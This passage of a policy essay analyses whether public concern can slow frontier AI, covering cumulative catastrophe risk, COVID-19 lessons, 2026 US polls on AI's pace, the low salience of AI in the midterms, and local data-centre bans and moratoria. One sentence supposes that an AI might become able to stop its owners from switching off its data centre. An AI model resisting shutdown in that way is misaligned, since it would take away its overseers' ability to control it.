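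The benefits also arrive together with the risks. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model adds a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe and makes doctors and programmers noticeably more productive. Anyone who objects to a particular model is asking people to give up a visible benefit to avoid a half-percent risk. After 40 such models, if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18 percent, even though nobody ever had to approve a risk that large.

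People get used to each level of AI capability, and they tend to compare a new system with the one they used last year rather than with the world before AI. *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk* lists several biases that could distort judgement here, chosen because other psychologists had replicated the experiments behind them. One is the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like something simply because they encounter it often. Experiments on this effect mostly used words and pictures, so applying it to a dangerous technology is partly a guess. Familiarity could also have the opposite effect, since someone who uses AI every day is well placed to notice how fast it is improving.

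### The opposite error

Stefan Schubert's *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016) set out the idea that pessimists often forget that other people can also foresee problems. Barnett took up Schubert's complaint about "sleepwalking". Schubert's examples included Marx, who predicted that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, and forecasts that the world would run out of resources.

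Schubert suggested two reasons why forecasts underestimate people's responses. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and many predictions are really warnings. Saying that disaster will come "unless we act" sounds less alarming than saying that it will come, because everybody assumes people will take some action. The unconditional prediction may therefore do more to prevent the disaster, and so make itself false. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional forecasts for this reason.

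Commenters gave Schubert many cases where people did sleepwalk into disaster. Diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War, and the crew of the *Titanic* had over two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats. Schubert answered that he meant that people tend to be too pessimistic on average, which is difficult to test without a fair sample of predictions. He also listed five conditions that make sleepwalking likelier: the disaster comes too fast, people cannot easily observe it, voters care more about other things, rivalry or free-riding hinders action, or the problem is technically harder than it looked. AI could plausibly meet all five.

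The pandemic gives Schubert some support, however. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (2020) collects forecasts from early in the outbreak that proved much too pessimistic. On 1 March, Wei Dai expected 190 to 760 million people to die. The WHO later estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Behavioural scientists advising the British government doubted that people would obey a strict lockdown, but most people did. Part of the error came from early data that exaggerated how many patients would need a hospital, but the essay attributes much of it to how strongly governments and individuals reacted to danger in the short term, even though they had planned badly.

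This reaction worked rather like a thermostat. In the United States, the average number of people each infected person infected (R) stayed close to 1 for months, apparently because people became careful when cases rose and relaxed when they fell. European lockdowns pushed R down to between 0.6 and 0.8. According to the essay, the same late measures would have stopped a virus that initially spread from each case to only 1.5 to 2 others, but would have been hopeless against one that spread to eight.

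In the essay's scenario, AI follows the same course. Small disasters teach people little for a couple of years, and then everyone suddenly demands bans, either just before the crisis or just too late. One commenter doubted that people would react the same way to AI, because those who stayed at home in 2020 were protecting themselves. This objection is strong because avoiding chatbots does not protect anyone from another person's superintelligence, so frightened people would have to act through their governments.

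Successful prevention can also lead people to think the warnings were exaggerated. Many people now remember the Y2K bug, a flaw in how computers stored dates, as hype, although programmers worked hard to fix it before the year 2000. According to *Pandemic ethics* (2020), the remaining faults still gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome.

A later retrospective on the whole pandemic, *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, predicts a response between the extremes, with partial fixes, much politicised misinformation and no ban. It expects AI to remain in use even after killing millions of people, much as the virus stayed in circulation, and concludes that people who worry about AI overrate the worst outcomes. A commenter replied that the median outcome could itself be extinction, if most of the possibilities end that way. The comparison with the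 virus is also weak, because the virus persisted by copying itself in people and animals, whereas the owners of a data centre can switch it off, at least while the AI cannot yet stop them.

### What carries over from COVID-19

The failure to prepare is the part of the pandemic comparison that applies best to AI, since a gradual takeoff also consists largely of years in which the worst has not happened yet. Governments were slow to prepare even after COVID-19 struck. In May 2021 the Independent Panel asked for an international pandemic convention within six months, but the WHO's members took four years to adopt an agreement. *No Time to Gamble* (Clark and Johnson Sirleaf, 2024), a review by the panel's former chairs of progress on its proposals, found "a dangerous lack of progress". Bill Gates, who had warned about pandemics for years before 2020, now makes a similar complaint about AI: "Governments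 are way behind on this one" (*Governments worldwide are way behind on AI, says Bill Gates*, The Straits Times, 2026).

The strong reaction to COVID-19 in March 2020 is a less reliable guide to how institutions would respond to AI. It depended on daily counts of cases and deaths, and on a danger that people could partly avoid on their own. But a halt to frontier AI would at first need the cooperation of only a few companies and their chip suppliers, while a lockdown needs the cooperation of millions of households.

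Shah's argument about time has also weakened since 2020, because he assumed there would be several years to make the main decisions. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, a two-month delay would take up a large part of the time available.

Delay also made the eventual response harsher. Hallett found that if Britain had introduced its milder restrictions of 16 March sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. Governments that wait for an emergency before acting on AI may likewise have only crude measures left that would work in time, such as closing data centres.

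## Do people want AI slowed, and does it change how they vote?

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, but hardly any of them treated it as their top issue when they voted in November 2026. Their concern gives politicians a reason to slow AI down, but politicians who look only at voters' priorities have little reason to do anything.

### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) gathers five national polls from that year. Across the polls, between 55 and 77 percent of respondents thought AI was moving too fast, or that companies should slow down or stop.

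| Pollster and dates | Sample | Question | Answers favouring slower AI | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is "the use of artificial intelligence" moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should US companies do about "the speed of A.I. research and development"? | 12% stop, 43% slow down | 68% | 41% |
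| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop, or slow down, "developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down | not published | not published |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI technology in the US "developing too fast, not developing fast enough", or about right? | 64% too fast | 76% | 54% |
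| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 71% too quickly | 82% | 59% |

The margins of sampling error are 2.5 to 3.5 points, so chance cannot explain a 22-point spread. Most of the spread probably comes from how the questions were worded.

The CBS and Quinnipiac polls are the best pair to compare because both asked American adults, about a week apart, what companies should do. Quinnipiac's two restrictive answers were that companies should stop or slow down *until someone can evaluate the systems' safety*. Few people object to evaluating safety, so a respondent who mainly wants testing will tend to pick one of them. CBS asked only about speed and gave no reason for slowing. In its poll, 37 percent chose the current pace, compared with 14 percent in Quinnipiac's. Quinnipiac's phrase "powerful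 AI systems" also sounds more alarming than CBS's "research and development".

The other three pollsters asked what people thought of the pace of AI, not what companies should do about it. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still want American companies to keep going, perhaps because of China. Fox also asked about the *use* of AI, which has more to do with chatbots in schools and offices than with training frontier models. Its poll was in January, well before the heads of some AI companies called for a slowdown.

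Poll results also depend on whether people can answer "not sure". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February, 63 percent chose "too quickly" (75 percent of those with an opinion), 19 percent "about the right pace" and 16 percent "not sure". AP-NORC found nearly the same share as Pew for "too fast" but 27 percent for "about right", and some of those people may have had no view.

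Questions that force a choice produce the biggest majorities. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports a similar result, in which 77 percent wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23 percent wanted speed despite the risk of mistakes. The faster option in such questions sounds reckless, so the results are weak evidence of how much people would give up for caution.

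Polls by advocacy groups need the same care. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that between 82 and 86 percent of likely voters agreed with each of three statements about keeping AI under control, but people tend to agree with statements a pollster reads to them. The polling firm Data for Progress told likely voters about a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to halt advanced AI development until a federal regulator exists and to ban superintelligence. More than two-thirds backed it, according to Common Dreams.

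A majority therefore supports slower development under every wording. Support for a complete stop depends much more on how the question is put. It was 12 percent when CBS attached no conditions, 30 percent when Quinnipiac asked about a stop lasting until a safety evaluation, and over two-thirds when Data for Progress presented a pause as part of a bill that would eventually set up a regulator.

More people support safety rules for AI than support delaying it. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9 percent opposed it. In the same poll, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When they had to choose, 52 percent worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33 percent worried more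 about autonomous AI agents. A government could address much of the worry about misuse with laws on fraud and weapons, without restricting the training of frontier models.

### The parties have moved apart on pace

Around 1 June 2026 the two parties hardly differed. According to YouGov (2026), 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By early October the Democratic figure was 82 percent and the Republican one 59, so a gap of 5 points had become one of 23. The share of all respondents who chose "too quickly" was 71 percent in both May and October. (The October figures cover registered voters only, which may account for a little of the change.)

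In between, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, and President Trump rejected the idea because of competition with China. Democratic candidates then attacked the administration for resisting regulation. Many voters presumably followed their own party. Wei Dai's prediction that the issue would become politicised looks fairly accurate on this evidence, although more than half of Republicans still said "too quickly".

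The parties remain much closer on control. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that about 8 in 10 adults want the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. In a July survey of 5,154 adults, 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026). A politician who wants votes from both parties would do better to propose safety tests than a slower pace, even if the tests would cause delay.

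### Has concern grown as AI has improved?

Pew Research Center (2026) has the best time series. Since 2021 it has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

| Survey | More concerned | More excited |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% |
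| August 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% |

Nearly all of the increase in the share of people who were mainly concerned about AI came in the eight months after December 2022, when ChatGPT was new and people were first trying it. The share then stayed the same while AI went from writing passable essays to doing programming work that would take a skilled person days. This counts against the view that concern rises steadily with capability.

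However, the question doesn't measure how concerned people are, so someone who felt slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified in 2026 gives the same answer both times. Other polls do show a recent rise in concern. In March 2026, 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The figure was 53 percent in September, so the summer's news about AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems had no visible effect on it. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had improved for two years and then worsened in 2026, especially among young adults.

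Young people may have overtaken older people in concern about the pace of AI. In January, Fox News found that people over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to think AI use was moving too fast. By late September, Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 and over. The two pollsters asked different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

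Americans were among the people most worried about AI in the 25 countries Pew surveyed in spring 2025. About half of people in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited, compared with a median of 34 percent across all 25 countries and 16 percent in South Korea. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 72 percent of people would be more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, up from 62 percent about two years earlier.

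Chinese figures are harder to trust. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. But Ipsos cautions that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the general population, and some people may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. None of these surveys included a question about whether AI should slow down, so they suggest at most that public pressure for a slowdown would be weaker in parts of Asia than in America.

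### Hardly anyone voted on it

A week after the midterm elections, Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a webinar that AI was "literally the bottom option" among voters' reasons for their vote, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

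Surveys before the election had similar results. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI ranked last of 13 issues they cared about, although half of them thought AI was moving too fast. A new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a defeated congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed, commissioned the poll. Bores's group would presumably have preferred a higher rank, which makes the low one more believable. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters in the NBC exit polls were most concerned with economics.

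CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. This doesn't contradict Cygnal's 1 percent, because a voter can have several major factors but only one main reason. Data centres are also a different issue from the speed of frontier AI, since many people object to them over electricity bills and water.

The same exit polls show that a strong opinion can have little effect on how people vote. Most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted for Republican candidates. In Ohio, voters who opposed local data centres backed Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won the Senate race, according to CBS News (2026). But Brown also won independents and people who thought the economy was bad, so these results don't show how many votes changed because of data centres. Local ballot measures on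 data centres avoid this problem because people can vote on the issue without giving up anything else they want.

If 1 percent of voters decide on AI alone and split 80 to 20 for the candidate who wants more restraint, the margin moves by 0.6 points (0.8 minus 0.2) compared with an even split. In a race with three million votes, that is 18,000, enough to decide only a very close contest. If the same people would have split 60 to 40 for that candidate anyway, AI has moved the margin by only 0.4 points. If 10 percent of voters decided on AI, an 80 to 20 split would move the margin by 6 points compared with an even split, and few candidates in competitive seats could ignore that.

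Even these voters need a candidate to vote for, and they did not clearly prefer either party on AI. In April, Fox News (2026) found that 51 percent thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46 percent thought Republicans would. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a September New York Times/Siena poll put Republicans ahead by 42 percent to 40, the only issue in the poll on which they led. Both leads are within the margin of error. The apparent balance is also partly a result of how the question was asked. When AP-NORC let people reject both parties, 39 percent did, while 23 percent preferred the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans.

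This distrust extends to government as a whole. In Fox's January poll, 63 percent of respondents lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly, a share that had hardly changed since 2023. People who want AI regulated but expect the government to do it badly have less reason to vote for a candidate who promises it.

### Would the demand for restraint last?

Two models from political science give different answers. Christopher Wlezien proposed one of them, the thermostatic model, in 1995 after studying American opinion on government spending. In this model, the public acts like a thermostat. People ask for more of a policy when they have less than they want, and their demand falls once the government supplies it. The equation is R = P* − P, where R is the public's demand for more of a policy, P* is the amount it wants, and P is the amount it has.

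Defence spending is the standard example. In 1980 more than half of Americans thought the government spent too little on defence. Spending then rose sharply under President Reagan, and by the middle of the decade fewer than a fifth still thought so. Most of those who changed their minds did so because they had got much of what they asked for, not because they had turned against the armed forces.

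The strictness of AI rules can be put on a scale from 0 to 10. If people want 6 and have 2, the demand for stricter rules is 4. A new law that raises strictness to 5 cuts the demand to 1, although nobody has become less worried about AI. If more capable systems raise the strictness people want to 8, the demand goes back up to 3. The model therefore predicts that pressure builds while AI improves and governments do nothing, and that it drops after the first prominent law.

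That drop could be dangerous because few voters can tell a law that constrains frontier training from one that mostly requires labels on chatbots, so a weak law with a strong name might satisfy much of the demand. A successful pause could also lose support, since people may feel they have more restriction than they need if nothing goes wrong for several years. Barnett expected fear to keep extending a pause. In this model, that happens only if people want increasingly strict rules while the pause lasts, for instance because better chips make the next system look more frightening.

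So far, the polls don't fit the thermostat model well. AI became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, and Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety. Both changes should have increased R, but Pew's figure stayed flat, although it measures mood rather than demand for policy. The model also predicts that everyone would want more restraint after Trump rejected a slowdown in September, but Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions. The model works best when people notice what the government is doing, and until recently few had reason to follow AI policy.

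Anthony Downs, an economist, described the issue-attention cycle in 1972, when Americans had suddenly become interested in pollution. It has five stages:

1. A problem exists and experts worry about it, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms people, and they feel confident that society can solve the problem.
3. They learn what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
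4. They become discouraged or bored, and attention falls.
5. The issue settles at a low level of attention, with occasional revivals, but the agencies and laws from the second stage usually survive.

Downs would predict that attention to AI comes in bursts and that governments have little time to act during each one. September 2026 looks rather like the second stage. Warnings from inside AI companies were in the news, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) appeared the same month. Pollsters have barely examined the third stage. Quinnipiac asked about standards that slow AI development, but not about standards that raise the respondent's bills, shrink a pension invested in technology shares or delay a medicine.

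Wlezien's and Downs's models differ most when a government does nothing. In Wlezien's, unmet demand persists and grows with the problem, while in Downs's, people get used to the problem or give up on it. Downs thought the cycle applied to problems that hurt a minority, benefit a majority or a powerful few, and stop being exciting. AI in 2026 meets the first two conditions reasonably well. It may not meet the third, because new AI models appear every few weeks and any of them could start the cycle again. It would also stop meeting the first if a large share of people lost their jobs to AI.

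### Job loss and Barnett's forecast

AI is most likely to decide votes through job loss, because that would connect it to the economy, which voters already put first. Most Americans expect AI to reduce jobs. Pew found that 71 percent think it will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 65 percent said AI would reduce the number of jobs available.

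Far fewer people expect to lose their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 percent of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. That is a large change for a question of this kind, but nearly three-quarters of workers still think of AI unemployment as something that happens to other people or happens later.

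A clear rise in unemployment that people blamed on AI could influence the votes of many who had kept their jobs. Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet found around 1980 that American voters respond more to the state of the national economy than to their own finances. Pollsters might miss the effect at first, because a voter angry about layoffs may well tick "the economy" rather than "AI". This could already explain some of AI's low rank in 2026, though surely not most of it.

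It is less clear that such voters would ask for slower frontier development. They might prefer unemployment benefits, retraining or limits on layoffs, none of which would delay more capable models. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026 and heard a lot of fear about work from young union members, admitted that policymakers did not yet have strong answers. Timing is also a problem, because the AI Futures Project forecasts that AI could overtake the best human researchers before job losses show up much in unemployment statistics.

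So far, the evidence is mostly against Barnett's forecast that attention to AI's risks would grow in proportion to AI's capability. Concern jumped when ChatGPT arrived, as he would have predicted, but after three more years of progress, voters ranked AI at the bottom of their lists of issues. Attention could still catch up later.

A version in which attention rises in jumps would fit better. Anyone could see within minutes that ChatGPT was new, but many of the later gains were in programming, mathematics and research, where most people never see them. In March 2026, 51 percent of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). They had noticed some progress, but it had not yet changed much that they vote about.

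Barnett's reply to his critics, that strict regulation does not depend on AI being a top issue for voters, is a stronger argument. When 86 percent of people support safety standards and 9 percent oppose them, a legislator risks little with the public by voting for them. But while AI decides 1 percent of votes, a legislator also risks little by blocking them, and may please donors.

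## When has opposition to AI produced real restrictions?

Opponents of AI have had their clearest successes against data centres, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI models. In November 2026, voters nearly always sided against data centres where they were on the ballot, though hardly anyone chose a candidate because of AI. Councils have also refused permits for data centres, and New York has paused some of its own permits. These restrictions slow frontier AI only if companies cannot get the same computing power elsewhere.

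### What voters decided on 3 November

Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local votes held in ten states on a single day (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

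| What voters did | Contests | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Approved a partial ban, for instance on large sites only | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Approved zoning rules | 2 | Ohio |
| Required a public vote on certain large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Required financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Ohio |
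| Opposed data centres in an advisory vote | 2 | Illinois |
| Rejected a rezoning, a new land use or terms for a developer | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada |
| Declined to endorse data centres in an advisory vote | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Rejected stricter reviews of large projects | 1 | North Dakota |

Nine of the 40 results were advisory, and the other 31 have legal force. Some of those are mild or short, like the six-month pauses in Maine. Others would rule out any site suitable for frontier AI. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that Conneaut, Defiance and two other Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. The largest AI sites need a gigawatt or more, at least 40 times as much.

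Harwood's vote is weak evidence of how popular data centres are. Residents voted 325 to 105 against a rule that would have required independent technical reviews, a public hearing and written findings for large projects. Greenwood (2026) reports in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the rule would not have affected the data centre that the company Applied Digital was already building there. The mayor, who opposed the rule, objected to calling the vote a simple referendum on data centres. The campaigner behind the measure told Rogelberg (2026), for *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, that residents had heard about the project only about three weeks before construction began. The mayor had signed a nondisclosure agreement with the developer two months before that.

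The places that produced the other 40 results are not a random sample of America, because towns that welcome a data centre seldom vote on it. Of the 38 measures planned for 2026 by late September, 31 had reached the ballot through citizens' petitions (Byrne, 2026, *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*). People organise these petitions where a developer wants to build and many neighbours are angry about it. In Wilmington, Ohio, opponents needed 1,122 valid signatures, equal to 35 percent of turnout in the last election for governor, and a town that can produce that many is already likely to vote no.

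Some towns with strong local opposition to data centres never got to vote. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on a data centre's tax incentives, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. There is some evidence that opposition extends well beyond the places that voted. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of people in Ohio favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

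### Pauses by states, counties and cities

In July 2026 New York became the first state to adopt a moratorium on large data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul's order tells the state's environmental department to stop processing certain permits for data centres that use 50 megawatts or more. This is narrower than the construction ban of up to a year that news reports described. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out in *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order* (2026) that a project that needs only local permits can go ahead. The order also exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

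Lawyers differ on how long New York's moratorium on data center construction lasts. Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, describe a pause of up to one year. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine conclude that it lasts until the state finishes an environmental study, for which the order sets no deadline.

New York had few data centres, so the state gave up less by issuing the order than Texas or Virginia would have. But developers wanted to build there. In May, requests to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid were pending, more than 8 gigawatts of which had been added in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

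State legislators wanted to go further. In June they passed a bill with a one-year moratorium on new permits for data centres above 20 megawatts, along with environmental assessments, separate electricity and water rates, and labour protections (New York State Senate, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium, First in the*). Campaigners were still urging Hochul to sign it on 2 December, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026).

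Maine's legislature had passed a statewide moratorium on data centres earlier in the year, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt one project already under contract. A county in Maryland adopted a two-year moratorium, and Cleveland's city council paused new standalone data centres. Legislators from both parties proposed statewide moratoria in 14 states in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. By September some governments were adopting restrictions before anyone had proposed a project, according to the same group's *Briefing 09/24/2026*.

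### Why a site is easier to stop than a model

People living near a data centre can see and hear the problems it causes. They worry about noise from cooling systems and generators, the use of water and farmland, and higher electricity bills. A town that refuses a site gives up tax revenue and some jobs, but its residents can still use AI that runs on computers elsewhere. Opposing the building therefore doesn't require them to give up the technology, whereas voting to halt frontier AI altogether would.

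Local governments can also block data centers. A developer usually needs a zoning decision from a small council whose members live among the people objecting, and one refusal is enough to stop a project on that site. Relae, which tracks these projects, counted 16 that opposition stopped in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 7 a year earlier (McLaren 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Of the 16, local governments formally denied 7, zoning bans ended 4, and developers withdrew 5.

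A local ballot measure on a large site also needs far fewer signatures than a statewide campaign. The requirement was 1,122 in Wilmington and 413,487 for a proposed ban across Ohio.

Opponents don't have to agree on why they object. A farmer may want to keep the land in crops, a parent may worry about noise near a school, and someone else may fear superintelligence, but all three can vote against the same rezoning. For a law on frontier models, they would have to decide which danger it should address and what the companies would have to do about it.

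The local veto over data centres has limits. Saline, Michigan, opposed a $16 billion data centre, but construction began a few weeks later, according to Fortune (2026). In Monterey Park, California, 86 percent of voters approved a ban in June. According to Governing, the developer had already withdrawn in March, and nobody had formally campaigned against the measure. The vote mostly served to make the ban harder for a later council to undo.

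### From a refused site to less computing power

Nobody seems to have measured how much frontier computing power local opposition has removed, and the closest estimate is for electricity demand. According to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026), opposition led developers to cancel at least 25 American data centre projects in 2025, up from six in 2024, and those 25 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts. That is about 4 percent of the 106 gigawatts analysts expect American data centres to need by 2035.

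Cancellations have grown a lot since then, exceeding $260 billion for 2026 by early October, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Data Center Watch, which also counts delays, recorded 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance as $68 billion in US* (2026), so the trend is uneven. Heatmap and Data Center Watch both sell information about local opposition, which gives them some reason to make it look important.

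Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* values the data centre projects due to start in the United States between 2026 and 2030 at about $3 trillion. The $260 billion in cancellations is about 9 percent of that. Neither figure is a firm count of what would otherwise be built, because developers announce projects they never build and may apply in several places for one data centre. They are also short of power and grid equipment. In February 2026, up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due worldwide that year showed no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Some of the projects that local opponents defeated would probably have failed anyway. American construction starts are still rising rapidly, according to Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring Despite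 Some Bumps*.

Even a real loss of computing power may delay AI only slightly. Suppose that a company triples its computing power every year, and that refused sites leave it with 10 percent less than it planned. It then reaches each level about five weeks late. But if opposition slowed its growth to doubling each year, the company would reach the level it had planned for the end of the third year 21 months late. Scattered refusals look more like the 10 percent loss. To cause anything like the longer delay, opposition would have to spread faster than developers could find new sites.

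Developers have several ways around a refusal. They can go to another state, though Texas and Georgia may become less dependable, since EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) identifies both as high-risk. They can build on federal land, where local zoning generally doesn't apply. In 2025 the US Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Congress could also try to override local bans. Finally, developers can go abroad, as OpenAI is doing with its partners in Abu Dhabi. This would make a slowdown harder to achieve, because American regulators would have less control over the computers if they later decided to limit frontier training.

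When computing power is scarce, a company can also protect its research by raising prices or limiting customers' use. Customers' requests run on chips similar to those that train new models, so the company can give the freed chips to its researchers. The public would then get less AI, or more expensive AI, while the most capable systems improved at nearly the same rate.

A data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, so most sites that voters refused in November 2026 would not have opened before 2028. Most projects intended for 2027 are already under way, and later ones are more exposed to new rules. The new limits come too late to make much difference if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, but they could matter much more if Erdil's longer forecast is right.

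### Construction, deployment and development

Limits on AI can slow three activities: the building of data centres and their power supply (construction), the use of finished models by companies, governments and the public (deployment), and the research and training that produce more capable models (development). Slowing AI progress requires slowing development, so limits on construction or deployment help only to the extent that they slow development too.

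Opposition has sometimes restricted deployment. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month. Hollywood writers went on strike for nearly five months that year and won limits on how studios could use AI in scriptwriting. Neither action prevented developers from training better models. Strict limits on deployment could slow development by reducing the revenue that pays for it, but they might also free chips for research. The public would have less experience of what AI can do, and so perhaps less reason to worry about it.

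Limits on construction affect development more directly, because frontier training needs a lot of computing power. But New York's order applies to a 50-megawatt site whether it trains frontier models or stores photographs. It also doesn't restrict the computers that companies already own, which researchers can keep using to find better methods. If Kokotajlo rather than Erdil is right about how far better software alone can take AI, even a complete halt to construction might not prevent the most dangerous advances.

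A limit on development would avoid this problem but is much harder to win, because training happens out of public view and no town council has to approve a new model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not restrict how capable their models may be. The Sanders and Casar proposal would go much further, but Congress has not passed it.

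### Could people with different motives slow AI together?

Allies with different aims have often won restrictions. The economist Bruce Yandle's standard example, from 1983, is the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported it because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers gained because it removed their legal competitors for a day.

A similar coalition against data centres has been growing quickly. According to Data Center Watch, the number of active opposition groups more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026, and there were groups in 49 states. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth have become involved, and in November some leading Democrats in the House of Representatives called for a national moratorium on new data centres.

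Such a coalition could slow AI even if many of its members don't intend to, because each group can add a condition and a developer has to meet them all. The New York bill already combines the demands of environmentalists, electricity customers and trade unions. If legislators kept adding conditions without removing any, AI could face the same regulatory ratchet as American nuclear power.

However, developers can satisfy the groups one at a time. A company that pays for its own power stations, recycles its cooling water and funds a local school has answered most of the neighbours' objections. OpenAI and others have started to promise such benefits, as Rogelberg reports. None of these concessions makes a frontier model safer, so people who fear superintelligence would still object, but with few allies left. Disagreements can also be narrow, as in Maine, where Mills vetoed a statewide ban that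 she was willing to sign if it spared a single project.

The members also disagree about what should happen after they win. Someone who fights a data centre in Ohio because of the noise may not object to the same one in Texas. Extra local costs are also less of a deterrent than they were for nuclear plants, because chips make up most of the cost of an AI data centre. Companies that expect to earn a great deal from AI can afford to pay more for land, water and power, but they can less easily make up for lost time.

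For these reasons, the coalition seems likely to make construction slower and more expensive over the next few years, but unlikely to stop frontier development on its own. A national moratorium lasting several years would have a much larger effect, since builders could not avoid it by moving to another state, and it could slow the growth of computing power rather than slightly reduce the total. To get one, the coalition would have to stay together in Congress, but its members who only want lower electricity bills could settle for a law on that issue alone.

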